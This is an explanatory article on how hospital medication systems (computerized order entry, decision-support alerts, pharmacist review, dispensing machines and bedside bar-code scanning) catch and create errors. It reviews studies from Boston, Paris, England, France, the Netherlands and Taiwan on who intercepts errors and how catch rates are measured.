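# Clinicians catching and introducing errors in automated medication systems

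## How a drug order is entered, checked and given

Many hospitals now use machines at every step of getting a drug to a patient. A doctor orders the drug in software, which checks the order against a set of rules. A pharmacist reviews the order, a technician or a robot fills it, and a nurse scans a bar code at the bedside before giving the dose. The machines are meant to prevent medication errors, which are mistakes in ordering, transcribing, dispensing or giving a drug, whether or not they harm anyone. Doctors, pharmacists and nurses catch some of the errors the machines miss, but they also make errors, including some that would rarely occur without the machines.

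American hospitals assembled this chain over nearly fifty years. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) traces it from single-dose packaging in the 1970s, through dispensing cabinets in the 1980s, to order entry and bedside scanning in the 1990s. A 2009 federal law then tied government payments to the use of electronic records. The paper's other case, Helsinki University Hospital, installed its system in four phases between 2018 and 2021. Helsinki uses similar machines but places the human checks differently, which makes the two cases useful to compare.

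### Errors, injuries and near misses

The usual American definition of a medication error comes from *About Medication Errors*, by the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). It covers every avoidable event that could harm a patient or lead to the wrong use of a drug, whether a professional or the patient has charge of the drug. An adverse drug event (ADE) is an injury from a drug, and it is preventable if an error led to it. Kaushal and Bates (2001), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)*, give the example of a rash after ampicillin, which is an ADE in any patient but a preventable one only if the patient has a known penicillin allergy.

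A potential adverse drug event (ADE) is an error that could have injured the patient but did not, either through luck or because someone caught it. An error is intercepted when someone detects and corrects it before the drug reaches the patient. *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on the US government's patient-safety website, PSNet, uses heparin, an anti-clotting drug, as its example. An order for the wrong dose of heparin is already a medication error, even if the pharmacist spots it at once. If a nurse gives the wrong dose and the patient is unharmed, the error is a potential ADE that nobody intercepted.

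### From the order to the alert

A hypothetical 78-year-old woman with pneumonia, poor kidney function and a recorded penicillin allergy is admitted to hospital. On admission, a nurse or pharmacy staff member uses two sources to list the drugs she takes at home. Later orders and checks rely on this list, so if it omits a drug, the software cannot check new drugs against it.

The doctor opens the patient's record and picks levofloxacin, an antibiotic outside the penicillin family. Prescribers enter drug orders in software called computerized order entry (CPOE), or electronic prescribing. In its basic form, it accepts only complete, typed orders in a standard format, which eliminates illegible handwriting and the need for a clerk to copy orders out. Most systems also suggest a dose, route and frequency, and many offer order sets, which are ready-made bundles of orders for a diagnosis or an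 admission. The doctor accepts the suggested 750 mg once a day, but the patient should get that dose every second day because of her kidney function.

The software's decision support component then checks the order and gives advice or alerts. Most existing systems apply explicit rules to standardized inputs, according to PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), though newer ones learn from large data sets instead. In *OntoPharma* (2022), Calvo-Cidoncha, Camacho-Hernando and colleagues describe one Barcelona hospital's rules in enough detail to follow an alert from start to finish.

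Whenever a clinician there adds or changes a drug, the order entry system sends the checking program the patient's demographic data, prescriptions, laboratory results and allergy history. The program converts the hospital's drug names to those in its database and runs the rules. A maximum-dose rule contains an ingredient, a route, a limit, an age range and the alert to display. For atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, the limit is 80 mg by mouth in 24 hours for patients aged 18 to 99. The program multiplies dose by frequency to get a daily total, and if the limit applies regardless of route, it adds up all orders for the same ingredient. For example, acetaminophen ordered at 1,000 mg intravenously and 500 mg by mouth, each every eight hours, comes to 4,500 mg a day (the paper's figure of 3,500 is an arithmetic error).

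The other rules work in much the same way:

- An interaction rule names two drugs, and it produces an alert only if the two courses overlap in time.
- A kidney rule pairs a range of filtration rates, which measure how well the kidneys clear the blood, with the dose that suits it. The program uses the patient's latest result.
- The allergy check compares the order with the patient's recorded allergies, and an allergy to a chemical group covers every drug in the group.

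A kidney rule for levofloxacin would catch the invented order. The program would calculate that the order comes to 750 mg a day, twice the average daily dose allowed for the patient's latest kidney test result, and display a message. In Barcelona this would be a soft stop, an alert that the doctor can dismiss. Only allergy alerts there are hard stops, which block the order. Alerts at other hospitals interrupt doctors less. In the emergency department described in *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system*, alerts appear as a line of text that the doctor can read or ignore before confirming the order.

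Every such system has gaps, some of them deliberate. The Barcelona rules contain no doses for patients on dialysis and no dose limits that depend on the reason for treatment, as aspirin's do. For drugs ordered "as needed", they check only for allergies. The designers left out the mildest grade of alert to spare doctors needless warnings, and an alert that a doctor has ignored once does not return. Coverage also depends on the database. The Boston primary care network in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* compared each new order with the patient's active drugs using about 5,000 interaction rules, which a local committee had reviewed. When the emergency department switched to a cheaper commercial database, it lost its alerts for duplicate drugs and for drugs that conflict with a disease. The absence of an alert can therefore mean that the order passed every check or that no rule covered it,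 and the doctor cannot easily tell which.

### The pharmacist, the robot and the cabinet

If no alert appears, or the doctor dismisses it, the order goes to a pharmacist for verification. The pharmacist checks the dose, route, frequency and duration against the patient's age, weight, kidney function, allergies and other drugs. This repeats much of what the software has done, but the pharmacist can also consider questions the software may have no rule for, such as whether the drug makes sense for the patient's illness.

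A pharmacist's chance of catching an error depends on when she reviews the order. In the United States, Shermock and colleagues explain, pharmacists review nearly all orders before the first dose, except in emergencies and when a physician is present as the patient receives the drug. In the *ASHP national survey of pharmacy practice in hospital settings* for 2020, 92.5% of responding hospitals had some way for pharmacists to review orders on demand. In Helsinki, pharmacists have mostly reviewed selected high-risk orders on weekdays, and nurses could give the drug first, although the hospital has begun to move some reviews ahead of the dose. A pharmacist who finds the levofloxacin error on Monday morning can still stop Monday's dose, but the patient has already received Sunday's.

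Next, the central pharmacy fills the order. A technician takes the drug from the shelf, or a robot or rotating carousel delivers it, and a bar-code scan compares the package with the order. In *Automated dispensing systems*, Lehnbom, Oliver and colleagues describe machines that eject single doses from canisters into a strip-packing device, which labels and seals them. For infusions, staff can scan both the drug and the fluid that dilutes it, and some pharmacies photograph or weigh the result. These checks can catch a wrong product or strength, but not the levofloxacin error, because the package matches the order and the mistake is in the order.

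Many doses are kept on the ward in an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked store that records who opened it and for which patient, instead of being handled by a technician for each patient. Most hospitals distribute drugs mainly through these cabinets, according to *Guidelines for the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Cabinets*, from the American Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP). Where the cabinet is linked to the patient's record, a nurse can normally take out only drugs that a pharmacist has verified. In an emergency, the nurse can bypass this check with a cabinet override.

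A cabinet override is different from an alert override, and it can mean that a pharmacist catches an error too late to stop it. In a case from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a doctor ordered urgent morphine for a patient with a recorded allergy to it. The pharmacist noticed and contacted the doctor, but the nurse had already taken the morphine by override and given it, so the error was detected but not intercepted. The patient came to no serious harm, which makes this a potential adverse drug event (ADE).

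### At the bedside

In bar-code administration, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug before giving it. The software compares both with the electronic list of doses due and flags a wrong patient, drug, dose or time. What the scan can check depends on where the bar code is. American hospitals mostly label each dose individually. When nurses in Helsinki prepare doses on the ward, they scan the outer package, which identifies the product, but they have to check the number of tablets themselves.

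Most American hospitals give infusions a further check by using smart pumps, which hold a library of drugs with upper and lower limits. A nurse can override a soft limit but not a hard one. Some pumps also take their settings straight from the verified order, so nobody has to key them in.

At the bedside, the levofloxacin scans correctly because the patient, the drug and today's 750 mg dose all match the order. Only a nurse who knows about the patient's kidney function, or who questions the dose, will stop it. The nurse is also the last clinician in the chain. If she hangs the wrong bag or sets the pump wrongly, no colleague will catch the mistake unless a second nurse checks the dose with her, as some hospitals require for high-risk drugs. Blood tests may later reveal the problem in time to limit an injury, but too late to stop the error from reaching the patient.

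These steps work as described only if people use the equipment as its designers intended. A workaround bypasses a step the system requires in order to get the task done. For example, a nurse might scan a spare copy of a patient's wristband at the nurses' station instead of the one the patient is wearing. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019) treats many workarounds as reasonable adaptations to poor design. Even a reasonable workaround, though, can remove the check that would have caught a wrong-patient error.

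### Five things a clinician can do

An order may be right or wrong, and an alert may or may not appear. The clinician may then act in several ways, and the levofloxacin order can illustrate them all.

- She catches an error. The pharmacist sees the kidney result, phones the doctor and gets the dose changed.
- She misses one. The pharmacist verifies the daily dose.
- She introduces one. The doctor did this by accepting the suggested frequency. A pharmacist can do it too, by "correcting" an order that was right.
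- She overrides a correct warning. The kidney alert appears and the doctor dismisses it.
- She obeys a wrong warning. The patient's kidneys have recovered, but the latest result on file is a week old. The alert relies on it, the doctor halves the dose, and the pneumonia gets too little treatment.

An override means going ahead with an order despite an alert. It is appropriate only if the alert did not matter for that patient, so a high override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how good the alerts were. One measure of alert quality is positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Another is sensitivity, which *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of events deserving an alert that got one. Raising one usually lowers the other, because stricter rules for triggering alerts produce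 fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

People often blame wrong overrides on alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts attributed to their number and irrelevance, though its role is disputed. Automation bias is relying on automated advice instead of doing one's own checking. Experimenters measure it through omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because no alert appeared, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong alert. The PSNet primers use these terms in an older sense, in which an error of omission is failing to order something the patient needs and an error of commission is ordering something harmful.

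### Whose error it was

Introducing an error is the hardest item on that list to assign. The doctor clicked on "once a day", but the software had offered her that option. NCC MERP's *Statement Opposing the Criminalization of Errors in Healthcare* defines an error as a failure to carry out a plan as intended or the use of a wrong plan, both of which are things a person does. On that view the doctor made the error, since checking the patient's kidney function was part of her job.

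There is a good case for attributing some errors to the software as well. Kaushal and Bates warn that a wrong default dose can lead physicians to place inappropriate orders. Every doctor who opens the screen sees the same default, so retraining one doctor leaves it in place for the next. The same problem arises with dispensing cabinets when a nurse types a few letters and picks the wrong drug from the list. Here too, the remedy is to change the machine. ISMP has recommended since 2019 that cabinets require at least five letters, and it now wants better search functions too.

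Researchers often call an error system-related if the design or use of the software made it possible and it would be unlikely on paper. Some errors are hard to classify this way. A doctor can open the wrong patient's record on a screen, for example, but doctors also wrote in the wrong paper chart. Because the definition covers use as well as design, a person may still be at fault for a system-related error. The levofloxacin order required both a bad default and a doctor who did not check it, so it seems fairest to attribute the error to both. A study that attributes it to only one will report a different number of clinician errors from the same events.

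### Counting catches

Suppose pharmacists log 80 catches in a month at each of two hospitals. Doctors made 100 ordering errors that month at the first hospital and 800 at the second.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catches in the pharmacists' log | 80 | 80 |
| Errors present | 100 | 800 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 720 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |

The catch rate is the number of errors caught divided by the total number of errors present. The logs look alike because they record only the errors caught. A change in the log is also hard to interpret. If the second hospital's count fell to 40, its pharmacists might have grown careless or stopped recording what they caught, or better software might have removed most of the errors before they reached the pharmacists. According to ECRI's *Why benchmarking error rates is never a good measure of performance*, the easiest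 way to improve an error rate is to stop reporting errors.

The denominator also depends on the stage at which errors are counted. Suppose doctors make 100 errors and correct 40 of them after an alert. Pharmacists catch 30 of the remaining 60, and nurses catch 6 of the last 30. The pharmacists have caught half of the errors that reached them but only 30% of all the errors doctors made. Both figures are correct, so readers can't interpret a study's catch rate unless it states the denominator.

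Finding the denominator requires finding the errors that nobody caught. In its *Statement on Medication Error Rates*, NCC MERP calls for a clear definition of what to count and a standard way of detecting it, but considers this impractical for comparing hospitals. Voluntary reports turn up far fewer errors than active searches do, and search methods differ in what they find. A reviewer who reads every chart will find wrong doses that no one reported, but will miss a tablet that a nurse gave to the wrong patient and charted as correct.

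## Hospital studies of who caught medication errors

For six months in 1993, researchers in Boston searched 11 units of two teaching hospitals, Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General, for medication errors that had injured a patient or could have done so. A pharmacist's log includes only the errors the pharmacist caught, but these researchers also tried to find the ones that were missed. Doctors there still wrote most orders by hand, and only about 12% of the orders with errors had come in by computer. The results therefore mainly reflect what people caught before software began checking orders.

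For *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events*, Bates, Cullen and colleagues (1995) had nurses visit each unit at least once a day, ask staff about possible errors and read every chart. When the nurses found a likely error, someone from the same profession interviewed each doctor, nurse or pharmacist involved, under a promise of confidentiality. The study found 247 adverse drug events (ADEs) and 194 potential ADEs among 4,031 admissions. Errors caused 70 of the ADEs and, by definition, all the potential ADEs, for a total of 264 events. In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) then sorted the errors by the stage at which they occurred. They counted 334 errors because some events involved more than one.

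| Stage | Errors | Injured a patient | Not caught, but no injury | Intercepted | Share intercepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering | 130 | 41 | 26 | 63 | 48% |
| Transcription | 40 | 2 | 25 | 13 | 33% |
| Dispensing | 38 | 4 | 21 | 13 | 34% |
| Administration | 126 | 40 | 84 | 2 | 2% |
| All stages | 334 | 87 | 156 | 91 | 27% |

Staff stopped nearly half of the ordering errors but almost none of the errors in giving the drug. The gap was wider for wrong doses, where staff intercepted 35 of the 50 errors made in ordering and two of the 34 made in giving the drug.

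Nurses caught 55 of the 63 intercepted ordering errors, and pharmacists caught eight. Across all four stages, nurses made 86% of the interceptions and pharmacists 12%. These shares don't measure how alert each group was, because nurses had two chances to catch most ordering errors and pharmacists had one. A nurse was supposed to check the clerk's copy of an order before the pharmacy filled it, and a nurse saw the order again before giving the drug. Pharmacists also worked with less information. At one of the hospitals, they checked for allergies by eye on a computer screen and knew only about allergies that someone had noted on the orders.

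### The nurses' balance

In the table, nurses made 86% of the 91 interceptions, or about 78, while 126 errors occurred at the stage they were responsible for. By this count, nurses seem to have introduced about eight errors for every five they caught.

The problem is that Leape and colleagues counted an error again at each later stage where someone failed to catch it. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, they recorded one error each in ordering, dispensing and administration, because the pharmacist and the nurse had each had an opportunity to prevent it. Similarly, doctors wrote 15 orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy. Nurses intercepted ten of these orders and gave the drug in the other five cases, which count as administration errors even though the doctor made the original mistake.

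The published figures limit how large this distortion can be. The investigators found errors at more than one stage in 55 of the 264 events. If each event added no more than one error to any stage, at most 55 of the 126 administration errors were failures to stop an earlier error, and at least 71 began at the bedside. Nurses would then have caught about 78 errors and introduced between 71 and 126, so they could have caught more errors than they introduced, or fewer.

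Comparing the two Boston papers suggests that the top of that range is too high. Bates and colleagues attribute 34% of the 70 preventable injuries, or about 24, to administration. Their percentages add up to 100, so they appear to have assigned each injury to a single stage. Leape and colleagues list 40 administration errors that injured a patient. The other 16 or so were probably errors made at earlier stages that a nurse did not stop. The number of catches is also uncertain, because a nurse who stopped an overdose that the pharmacist had approved may have been credited with two interceptions, one for the doctor's error and one for the pharmacist's.

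Even an exact balance would be a poor measure of how safely nurses worked, because it depends on how many errors other people make, as does the count in a pharmacist's log. It also doesn't account for the number of doses. Leape and colleagues estimate that the patients received about 700,000 doses, or roughly 5,500 for each recorded administration error.

### What pharmacists caught on paper

Staff also caught a smaller share of errors at the bedside in *Prevention of pediatric medication errors by hospital pharmacists* (2007), which covers 16,938 orders for 678 admissions to the children's wards of a large teaching hospital. Pharmacists who specialized in children's care reviewed the orders and then monitored how the staff used the drugs. The researchers found 865 errors. Staff intercepted 78% of the potentially harmful prescribing errors, well above the 48% for ordering errors in Boston.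 But they intercepted none of the potentially harmful administration errors, which caused half of the preventable injuries.

Specialist pharmacists may explain the higher figure for prescribing, although each team judged for itself which errors could have harmed a patient. The hospital did not yet have computerized order entry, and the researchers estimated that it would catch between 54% and 73% of the potentially harmful prescribing and transcription errors that staff had missed.

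Bobb, Gleason and colleagues (2004), in *The Epidemiology of Prescribing Errors*, made a similar estimate for errors that pharmacists had already caught. For one week in 2002, pharmacists at a 700-bed Chicago hospital saved the handwritten orders they had to correct. They found 1,111 errors in 17,808 orders, a rate of about 6%, and nearly two-thirds of the errors occurred at admission. The investigators then rated how likely it was that order entry would have prevented each error.

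They judged that it would probably have prevented 64% of the errors, but most of those were harmless. The figure was 80% for errors that posed no risk of harm, 43% for the 128 that were potentially harmful, and 22% for the 214 that would have required extra monitoring or treatment to prevent harm. For the 342 errors in the last two groups combined, it was 30%.

Basic order entry prevents incomplete orders more easily than wrong doses. A doctor in Chicago ordered fluconazole, an antifungal drug, without stating whether to give it by mouth or by vein. Software that requires a complete order would have prevented that error. It can also check a penicillin order against a recorded allergy. Wrong doses were the largest group of serious errors, and the investigators thought order entry would probably have prevented only 20% of them, and another 52% if the software also had advanced rules that accounted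 for factors such as the patient's kidney function. Order entry would have helped little with the woman who wore a hormone patch but did not know which hormone it contained.

These are forecasts by pharmacists who were helping to design their own hospital's system. Pairs of raters who separately scored a sample of the errors agreed on preventability between 71% and 82% of the time. Bobb and colleagues also noticed that order entry might remove a useful check. When a patient could not remember the details of a drug, doctors sometimes wrote down only its name, and the incomplete order prompted a nurse or pharmacist to find out the rest. If the software rejects incomplete orders, the doctor may leave the drug off and forget about it, and no one else will know that the patient needs it.

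If the forecasts are roughly right, most of the errors that pharmacists no longer find after their hospital computerizes will be harmless, and pharmacists will still have to catch many of the dangerous ones.

### Pharmacists checking computerized orders

Software also creates errors for pharmacists to catch. At the Georges-Pompidou European Hospital in Paris, doctors have entered orders electronically since 2000. Estellat and colleagues (2007) studied the pharmacists' reviews there. Doctors accepted only 23% of the pharmacists' interventions (proposed changes to an order), and the researchers attributed 49% of the errors to the use of the software. Loustalot, Berdot and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of interventions by pharmacists*, repeated the study about ten years later and recorded 2,141 interventions over 13 months. This time doctors accepted 74%, and the pharmacists attributed 15%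 of the errors to the software.

Loustalot and colleagues credit the higher acceptance rate to pharmacists' closer work with the wards, which is plausible. In the earlier period, pharmacists reviewed orders in the pharmacy, but by 2015 they had joined ward rounds. Doctors accepted 85% of the advice pharmacists gave in person or by phone, but only 49% of the advice sent through the software. A large gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of ward, the type of problem and the potential harm.

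The fall in the software's share of errors is weaker evidence. The researchers attributed it to better knowledge of the system, but the pharmacists decided whether the software had played a part in an error, and they did not record every error. In one example, an order called for 1 mg of the antibiotic cotrimoxazole when the doctor meant one 400 mg tablet. No nurse could give 1 mg, so a pharmacist might add a comment to the order without logging an intervention. Doses that were too high or too low made up three-quarters of the errors that the pharmacists blamed on the software, and most of these came from choosing the wrong unit. Leaving out some wrong-unit errors therefore understates the software's share.

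The Paris data also show that not every intervention is a catch. Of the orders that pharmacists questioned, reviewers rated 42 as potentially life-threatening. Doctors correctly declined to change six of these, because the allergy records were wrong and the patients were not allergic to the drugs.

Abdel-Qader, Harper and colleagues (2010), in *Pharmacists’ Interventions in Prescribing Errors at Hospital Discharge*, studied a simpler system. At a 904-bed teaching hospital in northwest England, doctors wrote inpatient orders on paper and used software only for the drugs a patient would take home. They typed the first letters of a drug's name and chose from a list, which suggested a dose and form for most drugs. The system had no other decision support. The researchers searched four weeks of records from 2008 for orders that pharmacists had cancelled or added. They found that 630 of 7,920 orders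 (8%) were erroneous.

The researchers judged that 44% of the erroneous orders were system-related, which they called "computer-related". In one case, a patient almost went home without amiodarone, a heart drug, because the doctor had not selected the "discharge" option. Computer-related errors tended to be milder. The researchers rated 68% of them as serious or significant, compared with 85% of the other errors.

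Pharmacists corrected 83% of the erroneous orders without consulting a doctor. In interviews, they said they did this for minor matters, such as a nasal spray that a patient used only in summer, and most said they would call the doctor about a wrong dose or a contraindicated drug. Most corrections therefore had no doctor's response to measure. Nobody routinely checked the pharmacists' changes either, and they could have changed orders that were right. Half of the corrections came within about six hours, but 30% took more than a day and the slowest took 23 days. Some may have come after the patient had left, which is another reason for caution about calling all 630 errors intercepted.

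The largest collection of caught errors comes from a French national database, in which hospital pharmacists voluntarily record their interventions and can mark an error as related to the electronic system. In *Characteristics of pharmacist’s interventions triggered by prescribing errors*, Videau, Charpiat and colleagues (2021) analyzed 331,678 interventions from 319 hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Pharmacists had marked 27,058 of these (8.2%) as system-related. In one case, a doctor had entered 150 ampoules a day of the painkiller ketoprofen instead of 150 mg.

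The gap between 8% in this database and 44% in England may have more to do with how errors were recorded than with the software. According to an earlier draft by Videau and colleagues, pharmacists at 87 of the 319 hospitals never marked an error as system-related. Senior pharmacists marked 9.2% of their interventions as system-related and pharmacy residents 5.4%, possibly because experienced pharmacists recognize these errors more readily. The difference between uncertified software (9.4%) and certified software (5.5%) is almost the same size, and Videau and colleagues take it as evidence that certified software is safer. They may be right, but the comparison would be more convincing if the same people had judged the errors from both kinds of software.

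Studies also define software-caused errors differently, so a percentage means little without the definition used. The researchers in Paris and England included errors that the software had made more likely, while the French national study counted only those that would probably not have happened on paper. Both definitions require guessing what the doctor would have done without the software. In a review of 14 studies that Videau and colleagues cite, the software's share of prescribing errors ranged from 6% to 78%, with a median of 26%.

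Doctors in the national study accepted 79% of the interventions on system-related errors and 68% of the others. Videau and colleagues suggest that doctors considered the system-related errors more dangerous. A simpler explanation is that these errors are harder to dispute, as with an order for 150 ampoules a day. The results from single hospitals fit this explanation better, since the computer-related errors were milder than the rest in England and about equally severe in Paris. Acceptance also varies widely between hospitals. *Pharmacists’ Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards* reports a rate of 95.5% at a public hospital in Malaysia. The variation may partly reflect which problems pharmacists choose to raise and how they raise them, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the pharmacists were right.

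### The errors that no one recorded

Pharmacists intervened on about 0.8% of order lines in Paris, 3.3% of electronic prescriptions in Malaysia and 8.5% of discharge orders in England. The logs alone don't show whether the English doctors made errors ten times as often as the Parisian ones, or whether the pharmacists in Paris missed more errors or recorded fewer of those they caught.

Abdel-Qader and colleagues checked about 120 of the orders that pharmacists had left alone and found no errors. This is only partly reassuring, because the sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.5%, or some 180 missed errors among the roughly 7,300 orders that the pharmacists had not corrected. The researchers cite an earlier study in which an additional check revealed more than a third of the errors. Retrospective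 audits of complete records also find lower catch rates than the Boston and paediatric figures suggest. In pharmacies, observers can directly measure how many filling errors pharmacists catch.

Pharmacists' logs also leave out the errors that other people catch. In Boston, where investigators questioned everyone, nurses made most of the interceptions. The French and English studies recorded none by nurses because the researchers counted only pharmacists' interventions, but nurses there were still catching errors. Loustalot and colleagues mention that prescribing errors in Paris did not generally lead to administration errors because nurses had already corrected them. A pharmacists' log alone therefore cannot show whether pharmacists are a hospital's main defence against bad orders.

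Leape and colleagues in Boston also missed some intercepted errors. If a doctor phoned in a wrong dose and the nurse queried it before writing it down, there was no record of the error. They therefore thought the true interception rate might be considerably higher. They were also sure that they had missed other errors, which would make the true rate lower. It is unknown how far the two omissions offset each other.

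Both problems are worst at the bedside. A nurse who picks up the wrong syringe, reads the label and puts it back has caught her own error, but she is unlikely to report it and it won't appear in the chart. If she gives a wrong drug without noticing, the chart won't show that either. The figure of two catches in 126 is therefore weak evidence of how often nurses notice their own mistakes.

Few other people were in a position to notice administration errors. In Boston, a bad order passed a nurse, a pharmacist and usually a second check by a nurse before it could hurt anyone, while a pump set to the wrong rate began delivering the wrong dose at once. Adding checks before the drug is given does little to catch such errors. On the children's wards, where pharmacists already reviewed the orders, the researchers estimated that computerized order entry would have caught at most 6% of the potentially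 harmful administration errors.

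## Direct observation of dispensing and drug administration

An observer watching a nurse give medication can see errors that never appear in the chart. In a pharmacy, observers can inspect each dose themselves and then see whether the pharmacist catches the errors, which lets them calculate the true share caught. Researchers can also plant errors, so they know the total before the test begins.

### Pharmacists checking filled doses

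At one academic hospital, observers watched pharmacy technicians fill 140,755 doses over seven months. The technicians filled 5,075 of them (3.6%) wrongly. Pharmacists caught 79% of these errors in their routine check. The remaining 1,060 or so wrong doses, 0.75% of the total, would have gone out to the wards.

A panel of physicians classed 23.5% of the undetected errors, roughly 250, as potential adverse drug events (ADEs), or slightly more than one a day. They considered about 70 of these serious and two life-threatening. More than nine in ten of the potential ADEs involved the wrong drug, strength or dosage form, so a pharmacist could have spotted them by comparing the package with the order, without knowing anything about the patient.

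Nurses would have noticed the mistake in some of these doses before they reached a patient. In Boston in 1993, staff intercepted about a third of dispensing errors. But the pharmacists may have checked more carefully with observers around, in which case they normally caught less than 79%. The observers also assumed the doctor's order was correct, so they didn't count dangerous orders that technicians filled as written.

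### Planted errors

Researchers can measure how well pharmacists catch prescribing errors by planting errors in made-up patient records. Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues (2013), in *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies*, sent the medication records of three fictitious patients to 57 pharmacies. A panel of hospital pharmacists had put 40 errors into the records, including wrong doses, duplicate drugs and drugs that interact. The panel chose important errors that left little room for disagreement, and decided in advance how a pharmacist should handle each one. Pharmacists and technicians then screened the records as they would for real patients and reported what they found.

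They detected 59% of the errors and handled 57% correctly. If both percentages refer to all the planted errors, as they seem to, the staff correctly handled nearly every error they noticed, and the difficulty was in noticing them. The detection rate is well below the 79% for filling errors, perhaps because a pharmacist can find a filling error by comparing the package with the order, but to find most prescribing errors she has to know what the order should have been.

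Staff handled more errors correctly in pharmacies that had qualified technicians, gave them protocols to follow, or checked children's doses by hand. Pharmacies with computerized checking had about 15 times the odds of handling an error correctly. However, only one hospital had no computer system, so Beex-Oosterhuis and colleagues rightly concluded that this comparison can't be interpreted.

The Dutch staff knew that the patients were fictitious and that someone would count what they found, so they probably looked harder than usual. *Pharmacies miss half of dangerous drug combinations* (Roe, Long and King, 2016), a Chicago Tribune investigation, tested retail pharmacists without warning them. A physician wrote prescriptions for pairs of drugs that are dangerous together, and 15 reporters took them to 255 pharmacies in Illinois and three neighboring states. According to the Columbia Journalism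 Review, the reporters gave their real names and answered questions truthfully, but did not say that they were journalists.

At a CVS in Evanston, a reporter handed over prescriptions for clarithromycin, an antibiotic, and simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Taken together, they can break down muscle and cause fatal kidney failure. The pharmacy sold him both within minutes without mentioning the risk. Of the pharmacies tested, 52% failed to warn the reporter. The failure rate was almost a third at Walgreens and 63% at CVS, according to ProPublica's *The Breakthrough*. It was 72% at independent pharmacies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Chicago pharmacies often sell risky drug combinations without warning customers*.

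The reporters could tell whether a pharmacist warned them, but not whether the pharmacist noticed the interaction. Some pharmacists may have seen an alert and decided that it didn't matter. In NPR Illinois' *Many Pharmacists Fail To Warn Of Toxic Drug Interactions* (2016), Ray Long, one of the reporters, blamed "flag fatigue", since pharmacy computers also flag things like insurance problems. He may be right, but the test couldn't show it because the reporters did not record what appeared on the pharmacists' screens.

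When researchers plant errors, the catch rate depends on which errors they choose, and a panel that picked subtler ones would have found a lower rate. The Dutch and Chicago figures are therefore best read as evidence that pharmacists miss a large share of clear and dangerous errors, not as estimates of the share of everyday errors they miss.

### New dispensing machines

Few hospitals station observers in the pharmacy, so most of what they know about filling errors comes from staff reports. In *The road to safer dispensing* (Alivio, Teoh and Mukadam), staff at a hospital dispensary in Perth, Australia, recorded 106 errors in 38,781 items at the final check during 2023, a rate of 0.27%. This figure, which Alivio and colleagues call the rate of dispensing error, covers only errors that someone caught and wrote down. If the technicians in Perth made errors as often as those at the American hospital,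 they would have made about 1,400.

Reported rates can be far lower still. In *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow*, Yu and colleagues (2025) followed a 2,202-bed hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, as it introduced dispensing cabinets, then bar-code administration, and then "smart dispensing counters". At these counters, pharmacy staff scan the code on a medication label, a light comes on at the right bin, and only that drawer unlocks.

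| Period | Orders dispensed | Reported dispensing errors | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new equipment (2017) | 15.4 million | 968 | 0.0063% |
| After dispensing cabinets (2017–2018) | 10.7 million | 406 | 0.0038% |
| After bar-code administration (2018–2020) | 44.2 million | 1,556 | 0.0035% |
| After guided drawers (2020–2023) | 56.3 million | 773 | 0.0014% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the equipment reduced dispensing errors. The drawers plausibly did, because they make it harder to take a drug from the wrong bin. Between the last two periods, reports of wrong drugs fell by 57% relative to the number of orders, but reports of drugs dispensed for the wrong patient fell by 67%. A light over the right bin does little to stop someone from putting the drug in the wrong patient's bag, so something else must have changed as well, possibly the staff's willingness to report.

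The starting rate is also hard to believe as a count of errors, because it is nearly 600 times lower than the rate the American observers found. The Taichung staff reported only four dispensing errors that reached a patient in seven years and 126 million orders. If wrong doses had left their pharmacy at one-hundredth of the American rate, there would have been about 9,500. The hospital also put 98% of its reports in a category that NCC MERP reserves for situations that could lead to an error, so it is unclear how many of the 3,703 were errors.

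Bedside bar-code scanning could have raised the number of reported pharmacy errors even if the pharmacy's work had improved, because a nurse who scans a wrongly filled dose discovers an error she might otherwise have missed and may then report it. This makes the small drop from 0.0038% to 0.0035% impossible to interpret. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody directly observed dispensing. To learn whether a cabinet, a robot or a guided drawer prevents errors, a hospital would need to inspect a sample of filled doses before and after installing it.

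### Bar codes at the bedside

At the bedside, observers mostly measure how many errors remain after all the checks. They follow the nurse, write down each drug and dose given, and later compare their notes with the doctor's orders.

*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) reports direct observation of 14,041 doses at an American academic medical center, comparing units before and after they introduced bar-code scanning with an electronic administration record. Excluding timing errors, the error rate was 11.5% without the system and 6.8% with it, a relative fall of 41%. Potential adverse drug events from these errors fell from 3.1% of doses to 1.6%. Timing errors fell by 27%, but the potential harm from them did not change significantly.

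If nurses made the same mistakes as before up to the moment of scanning, the new system stopped about four in ten of them. This figure overstates what the scanner caught, because the hospital introduced an electronic record at the same time. Staff had made errors in 6.1% of the orders they copied onto paper records. The electronic record eliminated this copying and the errors it caused, which may also have prevented some wrong doses at the bedside. The study also had no randomized comparison, so other changes on the units could have contributed to the drop in errors.

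The 1993 search in Boston must have missed many administration errors. Its investigators recorded roughly one potentially or actually harmful error per 5,500 doses, while observers in the 2010 study found a potentially harmful error in about one of every 32 doses given without scanning. Differences in how the two teams judged potential harm could explain part of this more than 100-fold gap, but hardly all of it.

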